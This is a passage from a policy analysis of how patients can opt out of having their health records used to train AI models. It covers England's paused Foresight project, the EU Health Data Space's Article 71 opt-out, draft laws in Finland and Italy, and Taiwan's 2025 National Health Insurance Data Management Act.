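NHS England's case study does not mention opting out or removing a patient's data from the model after training. A Type 1 objection registered in June 2025 would keep a patient's GP entries out of later extracts but leave the existing weights unchanged. Removing a patient afterwards would have been unusually quick, because the model takes four days to train and NHS England could have retrained it every month without the patients who had objected in the meantime. The pause has also prevented this retraining. While it lasts, nobody uses the model, but the model retains whatever it learned from patients who have since objected.

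### The doctors' objections

GPs learned about Foresight from the publicity. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) told NHS England in a letter that it was "very surprised and extremely concerned", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* (2025), which summarises a report in the Health Service Journal. The committee questioned whether the project was lawful and referred to an "apparent absence of strict governance arrangements".

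David Wrigley, deputy chair of the BMA's GP committee for England, said that the doctors had not known that data collected for COVID-19 research were training an AI model. He could not tell whether the correct process had been followed. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, he said patients needed to know that their conversations with a doctor would not end up in AI models without proper safeguards on sharing. The committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the ICO and to stop processing data for the model until the facts were clear.

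Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, said that GPs, as data controllers, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data beyond their scope. The college also warned that losing patients' trust would undermine AI that could improve care and reduce GPs' workload (RCGP, 2025). Neither body opposed AI in medicine, or research on GP records as such.

GPs' status as data controllers gave them no legal veto over Foresight. A practice is the controller of the records it holds, but once it supplies a copy, the national body decides how to use that copy and is responsible for it. However, GPs had been promised consultation through an advisory group on which both organisations sit, and they had agreed to the collection in 2020 on the basis that it was limited to COVID-19. Patients know their GP and complain to them, so doctors face many of the consequences when a national body breaks this kind of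 promise, and after 2014 and 2021 they had particular reason to watch for it.

NHS England replied that approved researchers had done the work in an environment that outsiders cannot reach, and that staff check every result before it leaves. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) also quotes NHS England thanking the committee for raising the matter. NHS England's defence concerned security, but the doctors had not alleged a leak, and data can be kept secure and still be used for a purpose other than the one for which they were collected.

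### The pause and the reviews

The committee emailed NHS England on 29 May 2025, according to the researchers' slides, and NHS England paused the project the same day, according to Merron. It announced the pause in early June and said its data protection officer, the employee who checks that it obeys data protection law, would review the project and recommend any further action. An internal officer is a limited substitute for the independent look the doctors had asked for. medConfidential complained that the officer had begun with the narrowest possible question and left aside whether NHS England's policies kept its promises to patients.

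According to medConfidential's complaint, minutes of the Advisory Group for Data from 5 June record that NHS England also ended the consortium's power to approve its own projects and required new ones to go through the advisory group. A week later, the group did not support most of the projects that the consortium had approved but not yet started. This is the best evidence that the consortium's process had been less demanding than the normal one. Commenting on the minutes, medConfidential argued that taking more data than each project needed was reasonable in March 2020, but not indefinitely.

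Existing projects continued, and Foresight was the only one on hold among the 71 that Merron listed for the Lords. Most of the titles mention COVID-19, but a few do not, such as a regional study to help policymakers tackle inequalities in heart disease. Titles are limited evidence of a project's purpose, but if the objection to Foresight was its weak link with the pandemic, NHS England had reason to check the others. medConfidential called for an audit of every project that had used the pandemic GP records.

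The ICO had begun to look into the matter by then, following a complaint from the BMA. In September 2025 it answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight but withheld part of the information (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a later article that is openly hostile to HDR UK, gives the fullest account of how the inquiry ended. According to the article, the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, so the complaint against HDR UK did not proceed. The article adds that the ICO found the project had not followed NHS England's own rules, but accepted that it was a COVID-19 project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance that it was.

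If that account is right, the ICO never tested the point that worried the doctors most, and purpose limitation only required the people running the project to describe it in the right terms. The ICO's approach is partly defensible, because a regulator is poorly placed to second-guess scientists about what counts as pandemic research. The group of GPs and the Advisory Group for Data are better placed to do so, but neither had considered Foresight before it began.

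In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the model, now called Foresight-E. The passages that medConfidential quotes confirm that, when NHS England stopped their access, they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and had calculated how well these predicted the effects of COVID-19. They had not yet asked for permission to take the results out of the secure environment, so nobody outside the project can judge whether the national model predicts better than simpler methods, or whether it needed 57 million people's records. The supporters' claims about saving lives and the critics' fears that the model has memorised patients are both untested. medConfidential argued in its 2025 complaint that the project had no plan for showing that the weights contained no personal data.

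medConfidential also seized on a line in the preprint telling anyone who wants access to the data to contact the Data Science Centre first. In its view this shows that HDR UK acted as a gatekeeper and so as a data controller, contrary to what it had told the ICO. The line is not conclusive. An organisation can handle applications on another's behalf without deciding them, although the consortium had approved its own projects until June 2025.

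To resume Foresight, the researchers could have applied to the Advisory Group for Data or waited for the rules to change. The consortium's other applicants rewrote their proposals, and the group then advised on eight of them, asking NHS England to ensure that any creation of data models was transparent. According to medConfidential, HDR UK never submitted Foresight to the group, and instead asked NHS England to let it move its work to a smaller secure environment, apparently in Wales. medConfidential also reports that a new direction in 2026 authorised uses of the pandemic GP records beyond COVID-19, which would remove the purpose objection for future projects. The direction would not fix the problems with the original approval, and patients who had accepted the collection as an emergency measure would have good reason to feel misled.

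NHS England's case study, last edited in July 2025, carries the notice "This research project is currently paused", and medConfidential still described the project as paused when it wrote about the August 2026 preprint. NHS England has kept the model in the secure environment. The dispute has delayed the researchers by more than a year because the project lacked a review that medConfidential itself thought it could have passed if the team had followed the agreed process.

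### The Health Data Research Service and the single patient record

Foresight's researchers depended on the pandemic GP records because England had no other national collection of GP records they could use. NHS England's secure environment ordinarily holds hospital, prescription and death records, according to the House of Lords Library, and only some practices supply GP records to research platforms. A 2024 review for the government had called central access to GP data the country's highest priority for health data, Pulse reported.

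In April 2025 the government announced a Health Data Research Service, with up to £600 million from the state and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity (Barrie, 2025, *AI to forecast health interventions based on nationwide NHS data*). It is meant to give researchers a single place to apply for national data. A single approval process might have prevented the confusion over Foresight, in which the consortium, NHS England and the doctors each had a different idea of who was checking. But a single process could also spread a mistake further, since one lenient committee would decide for everyone.

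A new service does not by itself change anyone's opt-out. If it supplies coded records that NHS England classes as anonymised, the National Data Opt-out will not cover them, and patients who don't want their records used to train AI will still need the Type 1 objection. The government's plan to share GP records with researchers began with people who had joined studies such as UK Biobank and agreed to the sharing. medConfidential says that HDR UK wants to extend such sharing to people who have not given any consent, and that the health secretary wants to take decisions about access to GP records away from the profession.

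The Health Bill of May 2026 would go further by creating a Single Patient Record, which would bring together a person's GP, hospital, mental health and social care records for clinicians and the patient. In the essay *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, Ali (2026), a trainee GP, accepts that a joined-up record can be invaluable for treatment but objects that the change would move control of patients' records from clinicians to politicians. At present, each GP practice decides, within the law, what to share and on what terms.

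Neither of England's opt-outs restricts the use of records for a patient's own care, so neither would keep someone out of a record built for that purpose. Training a model on that record would be a secondary use, for which the opt-outs should still matter. But a Type 1 objection, the only one of the two that had any effect on Foresight, works because the GP practice holds the record and can refuse to release it. Once a national body holds the same entries for treatment, the practice can no longer block their use, and a patient's refusal will depend on that body choosing to apply it.

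## 2022 to 2026: the European Union's opt-out right

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, gives people the right to keep their health records out of secondary use without giving a reason. It also opens health records to AI developers by listing training algorithms among the permitted purposes. Secondary use under the regulation begins on 26 March 2029, so no patient can use the new right yet. An opt-out will apply only to permits granted afterwards, so a developer who already has a permit will be able to keep training a model with the objector's records.

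### How the opt-out got into the law

The European Commission's May 2022 proposal would have let patients restrict what health professionals could see in their records but given them no such choice over secondary use, according to a reproduction of the text, *European Health Data Space*. *EU Health Data Access Proposal Should Not Include Opt-Out Model, Pharma Says*, an article from the drug industry news service Citeline, reported that the Commission was considering adding an opt-out. Health and industry groups warned that this could cause "scientific damage" and hinder research. Taiwan's health ministry had made a similar argument in court a few months before it lost its case in 2022.

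Governments negotiated their position in the Council of the EU, whose text during Spain's presidency in the second half of 2023 gave member states leeway over a special right to object and over extra safeguards, according to a Finnish Parliament document (2024). Austria's social affairs ministry said in March 2024 that the country had pressed for the highest data protection standards since the talks began (Gesund.at, *EU*, 2024). Leaving some choices to national law made it easier for countries that already reused records widely to agree with countries that were wary of doing so.

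The Council of the EU presented its compromise with the European Parliament to the member states in *Regulation on the European Health Data Space* (2024). Parliament adopted its position in April 2024 and the Council followed in January 2025. Every country must offer an opt-out, but each designs its own system and may in certain cases let public bodies use the records of people who opt out.

The compromise also limited governments' power under the GDPR to set extra conditions for health data, including consent. Recital 52 of the final text rules out such conditions for secondary use under the regulation. Recitals explain a law's aims and guide its interpretation. Countries may still adopt stricter measures for genetic and other molecular data, biobanks and data from wellness apps, and could arguably require consent there. For ordinary hospital records and insurance claims, patients can get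 no more than an opt-out.

The dispute then moved to how the opt-out would work. The drug industry federation EFPIA said it could be "extremely burdensome" for companies that run clinical trials, according to Citeline's *Pharma Industry Stresses Importance Of Getting EU Health Data Opt-Out Right*. In *Opt-out from secondary use under the EHDS Regulation* (2025), a position paper from the European biobank network BBMRI-ERIC, patient representatives asked countries to carry out the right in a harmonised way, which the regulation does little to ensure.

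### Which records, and for which purposes

Hospitals, insurers, disease registries, care homes, medical companies and makers of wellness apps must supply data when the national authority asks for them. The data include health records, insurance claims, genetic data and clinical trial results. Individuals and the smallest businesses are exempt unless national law includes them. A small family doctor's practice may therefore be exempt, although family doctors' records were the main source of conflict in England and Denmark.

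Article 53 lists six purposes. It reserves protecting public health, making policy and producing official statistics for public bodies. Companies and universities can apply for the other three, which are teaching, scientific research, and improving care with data about other patients. Scientific research includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms, as well as developing products. Germany's 2024 act already contained a similar entry on algorithms.

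The research must contribute to public health or health technology assessment, or ensure high standards of care, medicines or medical devices. It must also aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. Under Recital 61, research should be interpreted broadly to include privately funded work and the training of AI that could be used in care. A company building software to detect tumours would easily meet these conditions, but one that wanted patient records to improve a general chatbot would find it much harder to show that the training served health care.

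The use must also be necessary for its purpose, and the data must be proportionate to that purpose. An authority can therefore ask a developer why a model needs data on the whole population when a sample might be enough. In England, no independent body asked this about Foresight before training began.

Article 54 forbids anyone from using the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, set insurance premiums or loan conditions, decide on job offers, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. It also forbids activities that conflict with national ethics rules, but recital 62 excludes rules about consent and opting out, so a country cannot use them to bring back a consent requirement.

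These prohibitions are less clear for a model than for a dataset. A company might get a permit to train a model that predicts heart disease, and an insurer might later buy the model and enter its own customers' details. If the company had planned this from the start, it would have obtained the data for a forbidden use. But the insurer never had a permit or received any of the records, and if the model contains no personal data, Article 54 may not apply to it. The customers would then have to rely on other laws, such as those on insurance or AI.

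### Permits and secure environments

Applications go to a health data access body, the national authority that decides who can use the data. It checks that the purpose is on the list of permitted purposes, the data are necessary, the applicant is qualified and has a legal basis under the GDPR, and the safeguards are adequate. Applicants who want coded records must explain why anonymous data would not be enough. Those who need only anonymous statistics can file a simpler request.

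The access body has three months to decide on a permit application and can take three more. A permit names the people who may use the data and can last up to ten years, with one extension of up to ten more. Users work inside a secure environment that logs what they do, and the access body checks their downloads. The access body can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for using the data for a forbidden purpose, taking personal data out of the secure environment, or trying to identify a patient. It can also exclude an offender from access for up to five years.

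Applications must be published online soon after they arrive, and decisions must be published with reasons within 30 working days. Under such a rule, England's family doctors could have read about Foresight before its approval, if they had known where to look. Patients are not notified individually, however.

These rules put into legislation much of what Iceland's Supreme Court and Taiwan's Constitutional Court had found missing from their own countries' laws. They apply in stages:

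| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for countries to name their access bodies, and for the Commission to set application templates and requirements for secure environments |
| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use and the opt-out begin for most types of data |
| 26 March 2031 | The rules extend to genetic and molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts and surveys, and data on social, environmental and behavioural influences on health |
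| March 2033 | Deadline for the Commission to evaluate how the opt-out has affected research, public health and fundamental rights |

### Article 71, paragraph by paragraph

| Paragraph | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds |
| 2 | Each country must provide an accessible and easily understandable way to do it |
| 3 | An opt-out blocks permits and requests approved afterwards, where the person's data can be identified in the dataset. It does not affect earlier approvals |
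| 4 | National law may allow access to objectors' data for certain public purposes |
| 5 and 6 | Any such exception must be necessary and proportionate and protect people's rights, and users still may not try to identify anyone |
| 7 | Countries must notify the Commission of their exceptions |
| 8 | Data holders that do not need to know who the people in their data are do not have to find out just to apply an opt-out |

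*Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed reading of these paragraphs so far. It was written for TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project in which national health agencies prepare for the regulation, and is non-binding expert advice.

On their reading, an opt-out takes effect when the national system records it, so a paper form left in an office would not protect the patient. The system must be able to reproduce the list of objectors as it stood on the day of each permit. Countries may meet this requirement in different ways, but it is important because England, for example, had no working link between patients' objections and the agency releasing their data until 2016.

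A person who reverses an opt-out makes all their records available again, including those from the years when the opt-out was in force. Because reversal is free and applications are public, a patient could opt out while the access body was considering a project and opt back in after the decision. Her records would stay out of that project and any others approved in between. This would come close to a veto over individual projects, which the law does not offer, but patients would have to keep checking online for new applications.

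Under the guideline, a parent's or guardian's choice for a child stays in place when the child becomes an adult. Misek and colleagues suggest that countries write to the young person when this happens. They think an opt-out should continue after death, but accept that the regulation does not clearly settle this and that national law may need to.

One proposal is for countries to open the opt-out before the first applications arrive, for example one month before. The regulation does not require any such period. Seven weeks' notice proved too short for English patients in 2021, so a month would be a poor model for a system that depends on people knowing about it.

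According to recital 54, people must also be told about the "benefits and drawbacks" of opting out. Misek and colleagues want this information to be neutral and warn against measuring success by how few people opt out. Elsewhere they hope to reduce "uninformed or unnecessary opt-outs". Correcting misunderstandings is reasonable, but nobody has to justify an opt-out, so an access body has no basis for judging one unnecessary.

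### When the state can override a refusal

A country that wants to use the data of people who have opted out must pass a law allowing it. The applicant must be a public body working in public health, an EU institution with a similar role, or another organisation that carries out public health tasks or acts for a public authority. The applicant must need the data for one of the three purposes reserved for public bodies or for "scientific research for important reasons of public interest". It must also show that it cannot get the data in another way quickly and effectively enough.

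A company could qualify for an override if a public authority commissioned its work. For example, a health ministry might hire a developer to train a model for diagnosing a rare disease. Recital 54 gives rare diseases as an example of research important enough to justify an override. There is a good scientific reason, because a few refusals could ruin a study of two hundred patients. But patients with rare diseases are also the easiest to recognise from coded records, so the people with the strongest privacy reasons for opting out are among the most likely to have their refusal overridden.

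Commercial developers working for themselves cannot use the exception, so a drug company developing its own product has to do without the records of people who opted out. In this respect the opt-out is much stronger than the GDPR right to object.

### Two rights that do not trigger each other

Unlike the GDPR right to object, the European opt-out does not depend on the legal basis for using the data or on the objector's particular situation. Misek and colleagues treat the two rights as separate, so a person can use both, and using one does not trigger the other.

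The opt-out is narrower than its wording suggests, because it covers only secondary use through the regulation's own system of permits. If a national law lets researchers use a cancer registry directly, a patient who opts out under the regulation remains in that research unless the country decides to apply the opt-out there too. Hospitals can also keep using the patient's data for research under the GDPR and national law. If a patient tells a hospital clerk, "I don't want my data used for anything except my care," carrying out that wish may require several different procedures. Misek and colleagues recommend that countries decide how staff should interpret such general statements.

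The English experience with Foresight suggests that patients will not realise on their own that an opt-out may not cover every channel. A country could avoid this problem by applying one choice to all its channels, which the regulation allows but does not require.

### Coded and anonymous data

The right covers personal data, so opting out has no effect on data that are already anonymous. But anonymising records is itself a use of personal data, so Misek and colleagues conclude that an access body must remove objectors before it anonymises records for secondary use or calculates a statistic in answer to a request. This gives patients more protection than England's National Data Opt-out does. Opting out still does not affect data that a hospital anonymises for another lawful reason.

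Misek and colleagues cite paragraph 8 of Article 71 as the rule that excludes anonymous data, but the paragraph deals with data holders that cannot identify the person who opted out. Suppose a research institute holds coded records of 5,000 heart patients, and only the hospitals can match the codes to names. If Margaret Ellis, the invented patient, is among them and opts out, the institute cannot tell which record is hers. Under paragraph 8, it does not have to obtain the key to find her record, so it can keep making her data available, even though they are still personal data for the hospital.

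The guideline is not quite consistent on this case. Misek and colleagues write that the regulation allows no "backdoor" use of objectors' data and that datasets must exclude it. They also write that the opt-out covers coded data only if whoever applies it can identify the person by reasonable means. Both statements hold if the hospital removes Ellis's data before it sends the file. If the hospital sent the file before she objected, only the second statement holds.

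Paragraph 8 saves institutes from having to collect names they would otherwise never hold, which would be a strange thing for a privacy right to require. It also addresses much of EFPIA's complaint about clinical trials, because a sponsor typically has coded results while the hospitals keep the patients' names. A permanent research code like the one in Germany's 2026 draft would let a country find objectors without giving names to every institute.

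### Finer choices and other countries

Countries may let people refuse some uses and allow others. Misek and colleagues describe choices by type of data, by the organisation holding the data and by purpose. They advise a small number of meaningful options, because too few would weaken trust and too many would confuse people and be hard to carry out. The access body can apply a refusal only if it matches the purposes in the permit.

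An opt-out applies only in the country where it is made. If a Lyon resident broke her arm in Madrid, opting out in France would not cover the Spanish hospital's records, so she would also have to opt out in Spain. Misek and colleagues suggest that countries translate their opt-out websites and open them to non-residents. The process is easier for developers. A company that wants data from ten countries can submit one application, which the system forwards to each country for its own decision.

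The regulation does not require countries to recognise one another's opt-outs. Mutual recognition would have meant sharing a list of objectors, which is itself sensitive, and matching people across health systems that use different identity numbers. Sharing patients' records raises the same difficulties, yet the regulation requires countries to build links to exchange them when someone needs treatment abroad.

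### An opt-out between the permit and the model

Suppose a company applies in 2029 to train a model that predicts liver disease from French hospital records, and the access body and the hospitals each take the ordinary time the regulation allows.

| Date | Event | Ellis's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2029 | The company applies | She can still opt out in time |
| 1 September 2029 | The access body grants a five-year permit | She is not on that day's list of objectors |
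| 10 September 2029 | Ellis opts out | Her refusal covers later permits only |
| 1 December 2029 | Her hospital sends its data to the access body | The file includes her |
| 1 February 2030 | The company starts work in the secure environment | It trains on her record |
| 1 June 2030 | The company finishes the model | The training data included her alcohol dependence |
| 1 September 2034 | The permit expires | The access body must delete the data within six months |

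Under Article 71, the date of the permit decides whether an objection applies, so her record goes into the training data even though it had not left the hospital when she objected. Misek and colleagues explain that removing people later would damage the integrity of a study and make it impossible to check its results. This is a good reason to leave a finished analysis alone, but a much weaker one on 10 September, when no dataset exists and no analysis has begun. A fixed cutoff makes it simpler to apply the same list of objectors at every hospital, but the date on which the company gets access would also have been a fixed cutoff and would have protected more people.

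The company may keep training on her record until the permit expires. If it applies for a new permit to build another version, the access body must leave her out. The regulation is less clear about changes to the existing permit:

- **Extension.** A permit can run for up to ten more years. Since Article 68 describes this as a longer duration for the same permit, her record probably stays in.
- **Amendment.** The company may ask to change the permit, for example to predict addiction as well as liver disease. If the amended permit keeps its original date, objectors' data could serve a purpose that nobody had approved when they objected. Treating a new purpose as a new approval would be more faithful to the right.
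- **Updates.** A public body can apply for regular updates to its data. Read literally, paragraph 3 would let it receive records that Ellis's doctors create after she has opted out, as long as its permit is older than her refusal.

It is also unclear what happens to the trained model. Under Article 61, the results of secondary use may contain only anonymous data, and under Article 73 users may download only non-personal data. Neither article mentions model weights, so the access body would have to decide whether the weights were anonymous, probably by the EDPB's test.

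If the weights pass, the company can take them out of the secure environment and sell the model, and Article 71 does not oblige it to retrain or use machine unlearning for Ellis. If the weights fail, they must stay there. The duty to delete health data after the permit expires would then arguably apply to the weights too, which would force the company to give up the model in early 2035.

Article 61 also requires users to publish their "results or output" within 18 months of finishing. A developer would presumably comply by publishing a report on how well the model works. If an access body decided that the phrase included the model's weights, anyone could test them for memorised patient data, and the developer would lose much of its reason to build the model.

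Ellis could also try the GDPR right to object, which, unlike the opt-out, can apply while training is under way. She would need to give reasons, and the company could reply that it has only coded records and is forbidden to identify her. After the EU Court of Justice's ruling in the SRB case, it might also argue that the records are not personal data when the company holds them. The hospital knows who she is but has already handed over the file. She would therefore have trouble finding anyone able to act on her objection.

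The Commission could still address AI models in the technical requirements for secure environments, which it must set by March 2027. Slides from Finland's health ministry on Innokylä (2026), a Finnish site for sharing work on health and welfare, list these requirements among the topics for a committee of member states in June 2026. The requirements could specify how access bodies test model weights before release, but they could not change the cut-off for opt-outs, because the regulation itself sets it at the permit date.

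### Finland's draft law

Finland has had a law on secondary use since 2019 and already has a permit authority, Findata, so it has less to build than most countries. According to the Finnish Parliament, a May 2026 bill to amend that law aimed to make Finland attractive to domestic and foreign research companies while respecting people's rights. In June 2026 the government consulted on a further law to supplement the regulation. The Swedish version of that draft, *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen om bestämmelser som kompletterar Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning* (2026), names Findata as the coordinating access body, alongside the authorities that run the university hospitals.

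Under the draft, people could opt out for all data holders or only some, such as a private clinic but not a university hospital, and for all purposes or only some. They could also separately refuse the use of genetic data, other molecular data, biobank samples and data from wellness apps. They would opt out through the national patient website, OmaKanta, or in person at a service point.

Patients could not opt out of AI training alone, because the draft uses the six purposes of Article 53 as its options, and training algorithms is part of scientific research. A patient who wants to help cancer researchers but not AI developers must accept both or refuse both. Separating them would be difficult, because many cancer researchers now train models themselves. But if a country offers choices by purpose, patients would probably look for one about AI training.

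Finland would also use the exception for public bodies, with the same conditions as the regulation. The draft adds a requirement that the authorities send a written decision to anyone whose refusal they override. A single national study could require tens of thousands of letters. The cost might discourage officials from using the exception casually, and patients who receive a letter would at least know what has happened and could complain.

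Besides health records, the Finnish draft would cover social care records and the social insurance agency's files on people who claim benefits. The Finnish Centre for Pensions (Eläketurvakeskus), which would supply some of the data, opposed this in its *Lausunto EHDS-asetuksen kansallisesta toimeenpanosta* (2026), arguing that earnings records are not health data and should not be released under a health regulation. The objection also matters for AI, because a model trained on illness, income and social care together could predict far more about a person than one trained on diagnoses alone, as life2vec did in Denmark.

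The centre supported the government on other points, calling a single opt-out through OmaKanta the easiest and clearest solution for citizens and accepting the exceptions for public bodies. It also noted that the government had not yet set aside money for the changes. Hyvinvointiala Hali, an association of health and social care providers, welcomed a plan to let intermediaries supply data on behalf of small organisations, which would reduce their paperwork, in its *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle EHDS-asetuksen toissijaista käyttöä ja asetuksen seuraamuksia täydentäväksi* (2026). The government wants the law in force on 1 January 2027, but its rules would apply only from 26 March 2029.

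### Italy's separate route for AI

Italy passed its own law before the EU rules apply in 2029. Law 132 of 2025 declares the use of health data to develop AI for preventing, diagnosing and treating disease to be of significant public interest. Public and non-profit bodies, research hospitals, and companies working with them on research projects can reuse records without asking patients for new consent, once they have removed direct identifiers such as names. They can inform patients through a general notice on a website. They must notify the data protection authority, and may begin after 30 days if it does not stop them.

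Italy's 2025 law is quicker for researchers than the European system but protects patients less. Thirty days is a short time for a regulator to examine a large AI project, and a history like Ellis's is still recognisable without names. If Misek and colleagues are right that the European opt-out covers only data released under the regulation, an Italian who opts out in 2029 could still have her records used to train a model under the Italian law, unless Italy brings the two systems together.

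## 2025 to 2026: Taiwan's new law on insurance data

Taiwan's legislature passed the National Health Insurance Data Management Act on 2 December 2025 in response to the Constitutional Court's ruling, nearly four months after the court's deadline. The Act lets people keep their insurance records out of future research without giving a reason, but government agencies can still use those records for their legal duties. It does not mention AI. Opting out does not change models already trained on a person's records, and the Act leaves it unclear whether researchers may take such models off the insurer's computers.

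### The interim opt-out

The health ministry announced draft rules in March 2024, and the Cabinet approved a bill in May 2025. On 9 June a legislative committee worked through the first 13 articles, agreed on three and put off the other ten. The court's deadline passed on 12 August without a law. Under its ruling, people could then stop the secondary use of their records, so the insurer issued interim directions telling them how.

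The Taipei Times reported that people could opt out at a regional office or through the insurer's phone app. The form divides the records into four kinds: insurance details such as salary band; visits and prescriptions; scans and pathology reports; and test results. For each kind, a person can refuse access to government agencies and the bodies they commission, to all other institutions, or to both. A patient could let the ministry study her prescriptions but keep her scans from universities, a choice that England's single national opt-out does not offer.

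She could not refuse AI training while allowing other uses. Yet the researchers' form attached to the same directions has a box for training an AI model, next to the boxes for student theses and funded research projects. Applicants also state on the form whether they will make the model public. The insurer could therefore identify many of the projects that train models and could have let patients refuse those, although a team that trains a model within a funded project might tick a different box.

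According to an explanatory note for applicants, an opt-out requested in the first half of a month took effect on the 20th, and one requested in the second half took effect on the 5th of the next month. Researchers could use the records until the opt-out took effect.

The insurer did little to present opting out as an ordinary choice. Its public notice offered the opt-out to people with "special considerations", and in a Q&A of August 2025 it assured them that staying in had no effect on their personal interests because the data were encrypted. The court, however, had held that people keep an interest in their records after coding. The insurer also promised to assess regularly how opt-outs affected the data, but its next Q&A, four months later, does not include the number of people who had opted out.

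### What legislators changed

By 26 June 2025 the committee had seven competing bills. The health ministry (衛生福利部) commented on them in a written report, *審查「全民健康保險資料管理條例草案」等7案* (2025). Legislators secured several provisions that the ministry had not proposed or had preferred to leave to its own regulations. The Act itself now requires review committees with outside members, and officials must publish lists of approved projects. Legislators also removed "national security" as a ground for overriding an opt-out. The ministry had defended that ground by pointing out that Taiwan's data protection and telecommunications laws contain the same exception.

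They had no such success with AI. A group of 18 legislators led by Hsu Yu-chen wanted the law to define AI applications and to require an ethics and risk assessment with every data request that involved them. Projects already under way would have had a year to supply a statement on AI ethics and security, or lose permission to continue. The ministry answered each proposal by saying that AI is one way of using data, and that the general AI Basic Act the Cabinet was already considering should deal with it.

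A general law on AI is a reasonable place for rules on ethics review, since hospitals use AI on many kinds of data. But it is unlikely to settle questions specific to a registry, such as whether the insurer's staff may release a file of model weights, or what happens to the weights when a patient opts out.

### Who may use the records

The president promulgated the *National Health Insurance Data Management Act* on 19 December 2025, and the Cabinet brought it into force on 10 August 2026. In the Ministry of Health and Welfare's official English version (2025), Article 8 allows secondary use of the data to improve care, reduce health inequalities, serve public health and welfare, advance academic research and help agencies perform their statutory duties. It forbids applications to use the data for commercial profit. Under Article 9, only government bodies, organisations that the government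 commissions, and medical institutions, research institutions and universities in Taiwan may apply.

A drug company or an AI developer therefore cannot apply on its own behalf, as it could in Germany or under the European Health Data Space. It might still get access if a government agency commissions it, because the Act lets agencies commission "legal persons", a term that normally includes companies. The interim directions had limited such commissions to certain foundations.

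The ban on profit-making is also incomplete. A hospital may not apply in order to make money, but the legislature expected that some results would make money later, as diagnostic software might. Under Article 15, an applicant whose results bring "industrial benefits" within 15 years of the application must pay a share into the national insurance fund, which gives something back to the people who supplied the records. Hsu's group wanted to fix the share at 10%, but the Act leaves the rate to the ministry.

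Under Article 11, a committee convened by the ministry or the insurer reviews each applicant's project plan. Experts, civic groups and impartial members of the public must make up at least half of each committee. Changes and extensions need new approval. Researchers work at a place the ministry or insurer designates. Article 14 requires regular publication of the approved projects and their reports. The Act would not allow an arrangement like the one behind Foresight, in which a research consortium approved its own projects. However, it does not require officials to publish applications, so patients will learn of a project only after its approval.

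Those controls apply to research. Under Article 10, an agency that needs the data for a statutory duty applies in writing to the insurer, without a committee or project plan. It then handles the data under its own laws. Some legislators wanted agencies to submit an analysis of why they needed the records, but the ministry preferred to deal with supporting documents by regulation, and the Act does not require the analysis. An agency that uses bulk data must write its own rules on the purpose of use, staff access, incidents and deletion.

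The treatment of a model therefore depends on who trains it and why:

| Who trains the model | Committee review | Opt-out | Limits on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer, to run the insurance | No | No | The Act does not apply |
| An agency, for a statutory duty | No | No | The agency's own laws |
| A hospital, university or agency, for research | Yes | Yes | Articles 14 and 15 |

For example, if the insurer trained software on everyone's claims to catch billing errors, it would be using the records for their original purpose, and nobody could opt out. The insurer is interested in AI. On 8 September 2026 it held an international seminar on AI in health care and on data governance, and its head, Chen Liang-yu, hoped to learn from other countries how to bring AI into the insurance and medical systems, according to 三立新聞網's *健保署邀APEC各國專家 聚焦運用AI強化健康照護韌性* (2026).

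### Thirty days of silence

Article 16 barred the ministry and the insurer from accepting new research applications for the first 30 days after the Act took effect, giving people time to opt out first. *2026健保重大新制！「6大新變革」9/1上路，一文看懂最新規定、違者最高罰千萬* (陳, 2026) gives the dates as 10 August to 8 September. Anyone who did not opt out in that time "shall be deemed to have consented", although they can still opt out later.

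Legislator Lin Shu-fen's group proposed that officials stop research use of the data for a month, but the Act stopped only new applications. Projects that already had approval kept running, so a person who opted out on the first day could still be in the data those teams were analysing. Officials had to publish the right to opt out and the procedure, but the Act does not require them to write to anyone.

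In the Taipei Times, Y. Tony Yang, a professor at George Washington University, criticised the law's use of deemed consent. Yang wrote that the law "treats inertia as authorization" and turns a constitutional right into an administrative hurdle, because few people understand how the state uses health data. Yang argued that Taiwan should have let people opt in to particular research priorities, told them what their data had helped to discover, and given them a part in setting the agenda.

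The ministry had already replied to a similar point in June 2025. Wang Yu-min and others had proposed that the insurer seek consent in an insurance contract. The ministry said that the scheme is compulsory social insurance with no contracts to sign, and that collecting signatures one by one after 30 years would be unworkable. It also argued that the court had upheld research without prior consent and had asked only for control afterwards.

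The ministry is right about the law, but its reply undermines the clause it defends. If research needs no consent, the legislature had no reason to declare that 23 million people had given it. The legislature could instead have stated that researchers may use the records unless the person objects, which would have had the same effect and been true. Under the GDPR's recitals, silence should not count as consent, so a researcher who told a European partner that Taiwan's patients had consented would mislead that partner.

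### What an opt-out stops

Under Article 17, a person can stop the secondary use of all or part of their data. The insurer, 健保署, has 30 days to mark the record. Parents apply for their children, and those aged seven to seventeen must also agree. People can reverse their choice, and according to 健保署's *全民健康保險資料管理條例 QA* (2025), opting out will not affect anyone's insurance.

The record stays in the databases. The insurer still sends a coded copy to the ministry, and the mark only prevents the two bodies from supplying it to others. Article 19 allows two exceptions. They may supply it at the request of an agency performing a statutory duty, or of a court, prosecutor or supervisory authority. They may also supply it when someone's life, body or property is in imminent danger, but only a government body may apply on this ground, and it must publish its reasons.

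The exception for statutory duties fits poorly with the argument about bias that the ministry and the insurer made in court. The legislature based the exception on which institution does the research, although the harm from withdrawals depends on the study. For example, a university running the district study of pollution and lung cancer that the insurer's side cited would get no exception, however much withdrawals damaged the study, while an agency running it as part of its legal duties would get everyone's records, even if leaving out the objectors would not have changed the result.

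### A model trained before the opt-out

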